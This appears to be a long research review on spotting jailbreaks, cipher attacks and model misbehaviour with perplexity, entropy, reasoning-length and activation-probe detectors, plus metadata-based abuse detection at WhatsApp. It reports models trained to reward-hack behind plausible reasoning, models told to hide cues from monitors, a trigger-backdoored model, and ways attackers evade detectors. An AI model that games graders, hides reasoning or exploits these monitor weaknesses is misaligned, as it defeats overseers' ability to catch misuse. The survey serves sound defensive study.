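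In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested a perplexity filter on ciphers. They asked GPT-4o to decipher short texts, some harmless and some harmful. Without the filter, it deciphered 90% of the harmless texts in Caesar cipher exactly and 76% of the harmful instructions. With the filter, these figures fell to 10% and 6%. The filter therefore detected the cipher about equally well in both groups, so it could not separate harmful texts from harmless ones. It was also unreliable at detecting ciphers, since another simple encoding passed almost untouched.

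Results like these are often reported as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity as a detector of several kinds of jailbreak on six models. It scored 0.70 to 0.82 on one kind of machine-generated attack and 0.49 to 0.53 on one group of hand-written attacks. On cipher attacks it scored below 0.03, because the attacks almost always looked *more* ordinary than the harmless prompts.

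These prompts can have low perplexity even though ciphers usually have high perplexity, because the score covers the whole prompt and the prompts follow a fixed format that a language model can easily predict. A provider can instead score a text in short windows, as *Baseline Defenses* also did. This should help find a stretch of cipher in a long prompt, but every window is another chance for a false alarm.

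### Entropy and confidence as signs of a jailbreak

Newer detectors examine how the model responds to a prompt instead of how strange the prompt looks. Chen and colleagues expected a jailbreak to lower a model's confidence in the first token of its answer, because the request conflicts with the model's training or lies outside it. Their detector adds a short line such as "You are a good Assistant" to the prompt, rescales the model's token probabilities to make them less extreme, and flags the prompt if the most likely first token has a low probability.

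The method needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across the six models and four groups of attacks. Without the added line, the range was 0.05 to 0.98, because some models began their answers to certain jailbreaks more confidently than their answers to harmless prompts. The direction of the raw signal therefore depends on the model and the attack. All six models date from 2023. When attackers had full knowledge of the model and the detector, the AUROC for one model fell to 0.48.

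*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTRY, a system that uses the first ten tokens of the answer. SENTRY adds up how surprising each token was to the model, giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the sentence's meaning. It also searches the answer for typical refusal phrases, so it is not fully content-blind, although no person has to read anything.

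The researchers set the threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts. A provider needs no examples of attacks to do this, but the score flags about 25% of harmless prompts by design. In a test on seven models, where a third of the prompts were jailbreaks, precision ranged from 53% to 82% and recall from 33% to 100%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about one flag in 2,500 would be correct even at 100% recall.

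SENTRY also shows that this kind of score can make openly harmful requests look slightly safer than harmless ones. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 0.15 on harmless prompts, 0.44 on jailbreaks and 0.12 on openly harmful requests, which the model refused with a stock phrase. For Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training, jailbreaks scored no higher than harmless prompts, and recall was 33%.

Rubenbauer and colleagues report that SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard, a model that classifies text by reading it, on most of the models they tested. But Llama Guard, like SENTRY, was given only the first ten tokens of each answer, and they say it needs considerably more text. The comparison shows that entropy gives a quicker signal, which is useful for stopping an answer early, but it does not show that entropy is better than reading the text.

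In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted a model's activations about two thirds of the way through its layers into a provisional prediction of the next token, then computed the entropy of that prediction at each position in the prompt. Average entropy was an inconsistent signal of harmful prompts, but the trend in entropy was more informative. In Llama and Qwen, entropy fell from one token to the next more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and the share of such steps distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.94 in both models. In Gemma, the trend went the other way and the AUROC was 0.76.

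Nikolenko and colleagues set no threshold and report no false-positive rate. As a rough guide, if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would allow 90% recall at a false-positive rate of about 18%, or 45% recall at a rate of 1%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 200 would be correct at either setting.

These figures also depend on the harmless prompts being ordinary requests. When the researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC fell to about 0.35 for Llama and Qwen. That is worse than guessing, since a harmless prompt looked more suspicious than a harmful one in about 65% of comparisons. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

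The researchers describe this as a diagnostic finding that does not imply more false alarms in typical use, where most prompts are routine. That is too generous when harm is rare, because even if only a small share of harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, they would far outnumber the harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy but leave a comparison with simple length-based detectors to future work, so a token count might have achieved some of the same detection.

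### Long reasoning and hard tasks

Length is the easiest of these signals to measure, but an unusually long chain of thought can have a more ordinary explanation than misbehavior. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives one, based on an experiment in which small language models had to predict the output of 50 short programs. Each program had an original version and four versions that were harder to read but did the same thing.

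Models tended to be less accurate on programs that drew longer reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between accuracy and length. They solved 43% to 54% of the tasks in the shortest third by reasoning length and 20% to 28% of those in the longest third. But the reasoning behind wrong answers was not significantly longer than the reasoning behind right ones after controlling for program and model. Length reflected how hard the task was and was little help in telling whether a particular attempt had gone wrong.

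None of these tasks was harmful, so a detector that flagged long reasoning would have raised only false alarms, mostly on the hardest programs. Difficulty can also make length look like a sign of wrongdoing when it isn't one. Suppose that a model writes more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning on 60% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, whatever the user's intentions. If half of harmful requests are hard but only 10% of harmless ones are, the results are:

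| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long reasoning on hard tasks | 30% | 6% |
| Long reasoning on easy tasks | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total with long reasoning | 32.5% | 10.5% |

Long reasoning is three times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, but it doesn't help tell them apart when the tasks are equally difficult. If a provider flagged requests for long reasoning, more than half of the false alarms would come from the 10% of harmless requests that are hard, such as those from mathematicians and programmers. The provider could correct for this by comparing each request with others of the same difficulty, but judging difficulty usually requires reading the request.

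Short outputs are also ambiguous, because refusals are usually short. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried using length to tell refusals from answers and found that a keyword search worked better.

Length can be better evidence of encoding than of intent. Maskey and colleagues mention a cipher that turns a text into almost eight times as many tokens. A request with far more tokens than its answer seems to need may therefore be encoded, but it may also contain a long document that the user wants summarized in a sentence.

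### How early a model can give the answer

The length of a model's reasoning can also fail to reveal cheating. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, without doing the task as intended. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models that cheated in this way and wrote plausible reasoning to go with it. During training, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in these models as in honest ones.

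In one test, a question about the triangles in a cube began with its correct answer, 24, disguised as the problem number. The model worked through the geometry, reached a wrong intermediate result, and then switched to 24 at the end. Someone reading the reasoning might have taken this for an honest correction.

The researchers' method, TRACE, measures how much of the reasoning a model needed. It has four steps:

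1. Cut the reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
3. Record the average reward, such as the share of answers that the grader accepts.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning used and take the area under the curve.

The area is small for a model that solves the problem, because it usually can't answer until it is nearly done, and large for a model that copied the answer, because it can answer almost at once. For instance, if an honest model's success rates after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the area is about 0.18. If a cheating model's rates are 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the area is about 0.98. The threshold is the average area for the same model before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that it had not yet learned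 to cheat.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with language models that read the reasoning to look for cheating. In one test, a single trained model had a planted answer to exploit only some of the time. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the language model reading the reasoning reached about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training data contained a flaw, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

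These results are among the most encouraging for a method that does not interpret the text. However, they are F1 scores, which depend on how common cheating is in the test. If half of the responses are cheats, flagging every response scores 0.67. The programming result is therefore evidence of a large advantage over the reader, but not of a low false-positive rate. The flaws were also artificial, and the trained models were small.

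False alarms would come mainly from easy tasks. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the right answer at every cutoff, as a cheating model would. A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer also gets a higher score. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold using problems known to contain no flaw, but they did not test this. They also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to cheat in ways that TRACE misses.

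TRACE needs more than metadata, because the provider has to keep the reasoning long enough to cut it up and run the model on it again. In principle, nobody has to be able to read the reasoning as long as the model can continue from it, but the experiments did not test this. TRACE also needs a grader. Coding exercises come with tests that a program can run, but most chatbot conversations have no score to measure. The method also would not catch a user who asks for malware if the model makes an honest effort to write it.

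TRACE also has nothing to measure when a model writes no reasoning. The researchers had to leave one model out of a programming test because it had learned to cheat without writing any reasoning.

### Token counts in looped models

Recurrent depth lets a model repeat some of its layers before each token. Because the model then does more of its work without producing text, the length of its output may no longer be informative. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using two small open models called Ouro that normally run all their layers four times per token. They ran both models with four, six and eight loops. The larger model has 48 layers, so four loops give it 192 layers of computation and eight give it 384.

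In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that the model should take into account. A second language model then checked the reasoning for an acknowledgment that the first had used this cue. If *a* is the success rate with the cue and *b* the rate without it, at least (*a* − *b*)/*a* of the successes with the cue must be due to it. The monitorability score is the share of all successes with the cue in which the second model found an acknowledgment, divided by this minimum and capped at 100%. For example, if the success rate is 80% with the cue and 40% without it, the minimum is 50%, so finding an acknowledgment in 30% of the successes with the cue would give a score of 60%.

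When the researchers told the models to conceal the cue, the smaller model's scores fell on three tasks as the number of loops rose, while its reasoning got slightly longer:

| Task | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Tokens, 4 loops | Tokens, 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

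On the other five tasks, scores hardly changed. Averaged over all eight tasks, the larger model wrote 3,489 tokens with four loops and 3,459 with eight loops. Across models, tasks and two kinds of instruction to conceal, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. A provider that logged only token counts would have had no warning that the logic answers had become much less candid.

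This does not show that looped models are harder to monitor in general. The researchers compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When instructed to conceal, it scored an average of 79%, near the top of the others' range of 66% to 79%. The Ouro experiment also changed the number of loops only after training, so it could not test whether a model trained with more loops from the start would write less.

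Loops could also cause TRACE to raise more false alarms. If extra computation lets a model work out an answer before writing much, the model will look as if it had copied the answer.

A provider may be able to replace the lost signal by logging the number of loops for each token, which would measure effort that never appears as text. Ouro was designed to vary this number from token to token, although the software used in the experiment ran the full number every time. The count would presumably rise with the difficulty of the task, as written length does.

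## Reading activations when the model writes in cipher

A perplexity filter can detect that a text is in cipher, but not whether the hidden message is harmful. An activation probe might detect both, because it measures what the model computes while processing the text.

### How a probe works

Building a simple probe takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts with known labels, some harmful and some harmless.
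2. Run the model on each prompt and save its activations at one layer for the last token. The activations for a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's can reflect the whole prompt.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.
4. Set a threshold using examples kept out of training, for instance the score that only 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts exceeds.

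If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and σ converts *w* · *h* + *b* into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and *b* were −1. Then *w* · *h* + *b* would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, so *p* would be 0.62. A real layer has thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is still tiny compared with the model's own.

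Training finds the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability, and leaves the model unchanged. The score depends on the share of harmful examples in the training data. If half of them were harmful, a score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance of harm on a service where harm is rare.

### Why a cipher need not hide the meaning

A model has to understand a question written in cipher to answer it, so its activations should represent the question's meaning in some form. If the model cannot read the cipher, a probe cannot detect that meaning in its activations.

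He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of this argument in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They encoded text in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could not read. Probes trained on the original model did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The researchers then *fine-tuned* the model, or trained it further, to use the ciphers. Without being retrained, their best probe then reached an AUROC of up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. The ciphers were the same before and after, so this is good evidence that the probe responded to the text's meaning rather than its appearance.

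A model that cannot read a cipher cannot answer questions written in it either, which limits the harm a probe would miss. The exception is a model that handles a message without needing to decode it, such as an agent that forwards an encoded file.

High accuracy alone does not show that a classifier detects meaning. Gross, Lee and colleagues report in the research poster *COVERTLENS* that a linear classifier used the embedding of the first token to separate prompts that leak a secret from harmless ones with nearly 100% accuracy. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the model's layers process it, so the classifier may have recognized only the wording.

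### The cipher fine-tuning benchmark

The most thorough test of probes on ciphers is the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which Youstra and colleagues published in August 2025 in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. It concerns services that let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model on their own data. A customer can teach the model a cipher using harmless text, then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. A filter that checks the training data may not flag it.

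The researchers made seven harmful versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one for each cipher:

- Walnut50, Walnut51 and Walnut52 each replace the letters according to a different scrambled alphabet.
- ASCII replaces every character with its standard numerical code.
- Keyed Polybius replaces letters with positions in a grid.
- Endspeak turns each word into a line of poetry that ends with it, and Startspeak puts the word at the start of the line.

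They also tried two more secure ciphers, including a simple version of RSA, but dropped them because the model could not produce harmful answers in them.

For comparison, they made six harmless versions: two for general questions and instructions, two for protein science, and two trained on existing question-and-answer data. They added 57 more, one for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

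The probe used the last token's activations at layer 32 of the model's 80. Its training data came from several fine-tuned versions at once, including four of the cipher versions. The researchers kept the other three ciphers for testing. They compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation tool, a Claude model that read the exchange, and the fine-tuned model judging its own inputs. The instructions for the last two told them to watch for encoded messages. The table gives each monitor's recall on harmful prompts:

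| Cipher | In the probe's training data? | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Claude | Moderation tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCII | Yes | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Startspeak | Yes | 100% | 87.4% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Walnut50 | Yes | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Walnut51 | Yes | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Walnut52 | No | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Endspeak | No | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
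| Keyed Polybius | No | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

The probe averaged 99.4%, which matches the paper's headline figure of over 99%, but its recall on Walnut52 was lower. On the ciphers that look like gibberish, where following the instruction to reject encoded text was enough, Claude did at least as well as the probe, and the fine-tuned model was at most 0.3 percentage points behind. The probe's advantage was on the two poetry ciphers, which look like ordinary writing. Youstra and colleagues count keyed Polybius as a new family of ciphers but also describe it as another simple substitution cipher, so it may not have been very different from those in training.

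The false-positive rate is harder to determine because the results table gives accuracy on the harmless versions of the model, not false-positive rates. The probe scored 100% on five of the seven test sets, 99.9% on long protein questions and 99.6% on Pure-Dove, a set of general conversations. If these sets contained only harmless prompts, its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 0.4%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a 0.4% rate would mean that only about 1 flag in 40 was correct.

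However, the sets may have included harmful prompts. According to the paper, the researchers also tested each harmless version on plainly harmful requests. The moderation tool scored only 66% to 79% on six of the sets, more plausibly because it missed harmful requests than because it flagged a quarter of ordinary questions. If half of the prompts were harmful, an accuracy of 99.6% could mean a false-positive rate as high as 0.8%. The paper describes the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate".

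A larger problem is that all the enciphered prompts in CIFR were harmful and went to maliciously fine-tuned models, while the harmless prompts were in plain text and went to ordinary ones. A probe that detected only the use of a cipher would have scored just as well. In practice, such a probe would also flag people who use codes for fun, as the perplexity filter that Maskey and colleagues tested did.

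Another of CIFR's results fits this explanation. When trained only on plain text, the probe was poor at detecting harm in ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to its training improved it dramatically. The added examples may have taught the probe to recognize harm in any cipher, or only to treat any cipher as harmful. Results from He and colleagues make it more plausible that a probe can detect harm itself, because their probes worked only when the model could read the cipher. A provider could find out which of the two its own probe had learned by sending the same model harmless and harmful prompts in the same cipher.

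### Harm in a hundred directions

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a linear probe measures only how far the activations lie along it. Youstra and colleagues checked whether other directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts. They fitted a probe, removed everything it could measure from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They did this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes separated the groups almost perfectly, and later ones did better than guessing until about the 300th.

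They conclude that harmfulness occupies a *subspace* with many independent directions, and that any one probe may miss harm that lies in directions other than its own. If two prompts differ only at right angles to *w*, the probe gives both the same score. A probe trained on one kind of harm could therefore overlook another kind that the model represents clearly.

Using many probes helps only if they do not raise too many false alarms. If 100 probes each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and made their errors independently, a monitor that flagged a prompt whenever at least one probe fired would flag 9.5% of harmless prompts. An alternative is to fit one classifier to many directions together, but this needs more varied examples.

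The number of directions may be due more to the benchmark than to harm. Harmful and harmless prompts in CIFR also differed in whether they used a cipher and in which version of the model processed them. Many directions would separate the two groups because of these differences, even if only a few directions were related to harm.

To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers pushed the model's activations along them while it answered. A strong push made the model explain how to hack into a computer but hardly changed its answer to a harmless security question. In their sample outputs, a strong push the opposite way also weakened the model's refusal to explain hacking. That would be odd if the direction ran simply from harmless to harmful, and it suggests that a large disturbance may be enough to disrupt the model's safety training.

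### What broke in Google's tests

CIFR's prompts are short and come from a handful of datasets. The inputs to a commercial service are more varied. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this variety affected Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

Their simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens. With *n* tokens and activations *h*(*j*) for token *j*,

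score = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *j* of *w* · *h*(*j*)

Averaging the token scores works for short prompts but fails when a harmful request is buried in a long one. Suppose that each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is +2. With 900,000 tokens of code around the request, the average is −0.999, close to the −1 that the code would score alone. Google's averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

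A probe can use the highest token score instead of the average to catch long attacks, but it may then also flag long harmless prompts, which have many more tokens that might score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with about 1% of short harmless ones.

The researchers settled on a compromise that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to some tokens than others, and then takes the highest average. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt:

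| Error | Simple average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
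| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe was trained without long prompts, so its results on them come from its design. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach solved every problem. The chosen probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages, and it flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as coding prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 flag in 80 would be correct, even at the probe's 0.7% false-positive rate on coding prompts.

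Google therefore studied probes as the first stage of a *cascade*, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model that reads the prompt. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade's estimated error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. By the paper's estimate, such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

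A cascade loses much of this advantage on text in cipher unless the second model can also read the cipher. In CIFR, the customer's fine-tuned version could read it, but a provider has good reason not to trust a model that a suspect has trained.

Other tests have found even worse failures on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. In some cases almost every answer was wrong. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the prompts. A near-perfect score on familiar data, such as CIFR's 100% on four ciphers, is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will perform on other data.

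### Reading activations during the answer

A probe can also read activations while the model writes its answer, which gives the model time to decode a request or put its pieces together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Some scattered a harmful question across computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model replace chemical names with innocent words in its answer. The disguises often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

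Anthropic's newer system runs a linear probe on every exchange and updates its score with each token. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens so a single odd token could not make a whole exchange look harmful. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a language model that reads the exchange.

When Anthropic ran this system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No tester found one method that produced detailed answers to all eight.

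These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how well the probe works alone. The flag rate still limits the number of false alarms. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the system would raise five flags for every harmful exchange, so its precision could be as high as 20%. That would be far better than any content-blind detector described so far, but part of this system reads the text.

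He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, found that probes of this kind could rely too much on individual words. A harmless conversation between biologists contains many of the same terms as a request for a weapon, and a few high-scoring tokens could trigger a false alarm. Adding more harmless biology to the training data had not solved this. They changed the training so that the eight highest-scoring windows all count, not mainly the top one, and penalized isolated high scores in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than the earlier ones. It still struggled with long professional discussions full of technical terms.

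*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) does not show that reading activations from the first tokens of an answer works. The paper studied *prefilling*, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that the model seems to have already agreed to help. In June 2026, it reported that a probe reading the first five tokens the model generated itself stopped all 40 such attacks on each of seven models, with no false alarms. This appeared to be the most direct evidence for reading activations early in an answer, but in November Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code meant the results were not supported. The paper's theoretical argument about the blind spots of some detectors remains.

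### Access, examples and new models

The most basic objection to probes is that only a model's operator, or someone the operator gives access to, can use them. An operator can use a probe even under zero data retention, because the probe can score a request while the model is processing it. He et al. see a further advantage for fine-tuning services that cannot keep their customers' data, because the provider can attach an existing probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe.

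Probes also need labeled examples of harm, which are scarce and unpleasant to collect, but developers can generate many of them. For chemical weapons, He and colleagues had a language model combine rules about forbidden content with invented users and situations, and write a harmful and a harmless request for each combination. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a few examples of the target behavior can be enough. Google's results suggest that variety matters as much as number, because its probes did worst on kinds of input missing from their training. For ciphers, the provider also needs a model that can read them, which is why Youstra and colleagues had to build seven malicious versions of Llama.

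A probe is fitted to one model's activations, and a new model may represent the same ideas along different directions, so the provider should expect to retrain its probes with each major release. Smaller changes seem to matter less. Youstra and colleagues' probe worked on fine-tuned versions that were not in its training data, and He and colleagues' probes still worked after the fine-tuning that taught the model a cipher. Retraining also takes little work if the provider has kept its labeled prompts, since it only has to run them through the new model.

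Attackers can evade a probe by adapting to it, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Reasoning that is never written

A model that reasons without writing still has activations, so a probe could in principle monitor its reasoning too. Researchers have tested this mainly on small models and on behavior less serious than crime.

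Some of the work concerns *continuous-thought* models. After each reasoning step, these models take a list of their own activations as the next input, where an ordinary model would write a word. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to respond to two trigger tokens. The first was meant to make the model reason toward an immoral act while still giving a moral answer. The second made it give the immoral answer, but only when the first was also present.

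Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested them on distinguishing prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither. The model gave moral answers over 91% of the time in both test groups. The probes' accuracy was 89% at the first step of hidden reasoning and fell to 58% at the sixth. Ramjee explains this as the model planning the harmful act early and then suppressing it. But in both training and testing, the prompts the probes were supposed to flag were exactly those that contained the first trigger. The probes may have detected only traces of that token, which could also fade over six steps.

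Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write their reasoning with continuous-thought models, which do not. All were based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained them to rely on hints in the prompt, then tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. A probe on the activations of the answer itself was the most consistent monitor for both kinds of model.

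The probe could work when the reasoning was hidden, but hidden reasoning made it less reliable on new questions about social situations. On math problems from a new dataset, its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.85 for the two continuous-thought models, not far below the 0.91 for the model that wrote its reasoning. On the new social questions, its AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 for one continuous-thought model and from about 0.78 to 0.53, close to guessing, for the other, but only from about 0.81 to 0.76 for the model with written reasoning.

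Neither study included recurrent depth, the technique at the center of the dispute over Astra. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that uses it, a version of the larger Ouro model with its usual four loops. A probe used the activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a prediction from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

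The probe predicted success partly by detecting how hard the question was. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But difficulty can't explain everything, because when the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. However, a language model given the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the activations may have added little to what was already in the text.

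Kirin also tested when such information becomes readable. Another probe used the activations at layer 8 to pick the best of several finished answers. It was right 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for guessing. An overseer who read only the first loop would have missed much of what a probe could find later.

None of these studies tested a probe for harmful intent on a looped model, and harmful intent is very different from a wrong answer to a puzzle. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which analyzed eight such models without using probes, describes what happens inside the loops as largely unexplored. One obstacle is that few models are suitable to study. Wang and colleagues, who used only monitors that read text, found just one open family, Ouro, that reasoned well and let them change the number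 of loops. They also tried Huginn, another looped model, but it reasoned too poorly and did not reliably follow instructions to conceal.

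## What operators do when they may not read the content

Messaging services with *end-to-end encryption* have dealt with abuse for years without reading messages, because only the sender and the recipient can read them. AI companies faced a similar problem in 2026 but chose a different solution when business customers wanted to use the most capable models without letting the provider keep their conversations.

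### Bulk messaging on WhatsApp

WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default in 2016. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), a white paper on how the company fights bulk and automated messaging, describes checks at three points in an account's life:

1. At registration, machine learning models consider the IP address, the phone carrier, and whether someone has recently abused a similar phone number or the same computer network.
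2. While the account is active, the system measures how quickly it sends messages, creates groups and adds people to them.
3. When other users report or block the account, the system evaluates it again.

WhatsApp automatically bans an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds five minutes after registering, because it considers such an account "almost certain to be engaged in abuse." Another sign of abuse is that an account keeps sending messages without ever triggering the typing indicator, which simple spam software may not be able to fake.

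Other signs are ambiguous. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have its number may belong to a spammer, or to someone telling friends about a new number. In such cases, WhatsApp also considers how suspicious the registration was.

Over three months, WhatsApp banned more than two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behavior. It banned about 20% of them at registration, before they could send a message. Over 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user reports, so WhatsApp identified most of them from metadata.

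The white paper describes mistaken bans as rare but gives no false-positive rate. WhatsApp banned about 2 million accounts a month and had 1.5 billion monthly users, so even if every ban had been a mistake, the false-positive rate would have been only about 0.13% a month. The precision of the bans is unknown, but if 1% of them had been wrong, WhatsApp would have banned 20,000 innocent accounts every month.

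Appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but not when the banned user gives up. WhatsApp also trains its models to predict which accounts it will ban, using past bans as examples. A wrong ban that nobody appeals can therefore teach the models to ban similar accounts.

Content-blind detection works on WhatsApp mainly because bulk messaging breaks the rules whatever the messages contain. The violation is the volume and automation, which are directly visible in metadata. Spammers also have trouble evading detection, because sending slowly reaches fewer people and using many accounts requires many phone numbers. In the hijacked-agent test by Abbasi and colleagues, by contrast, an attacker only had to add some padding to evade detection.

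### Which kinds of abuse metadata catches

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. The 13 respondents came from 11 companies and organizations. Their services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, which by then had two billion.

Pfefferkorn calls a technique "content-oblivious" if the provider does not access content on its own initiative. The term is broader than "content-blind" because it includes user reports, which usually show the provider the offending message.

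Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata to detect abuse. All nine used IP addresses, account names and the frequency or volume of activity, and eight used account age and earlier reports about the account. The table shows how many of the nine used metadata for each type of abuse, and which technique all 13 respondents found most useful. Rows do not add up to 13 because some respondents did not choose a technique.

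| Type of abuse | Use metadata (of 9) | Content scanning most useful | Metadata most useful | User reports most useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behavior | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phishing or malware | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Other child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
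| Terrorism | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Harassment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Pornography | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar violations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
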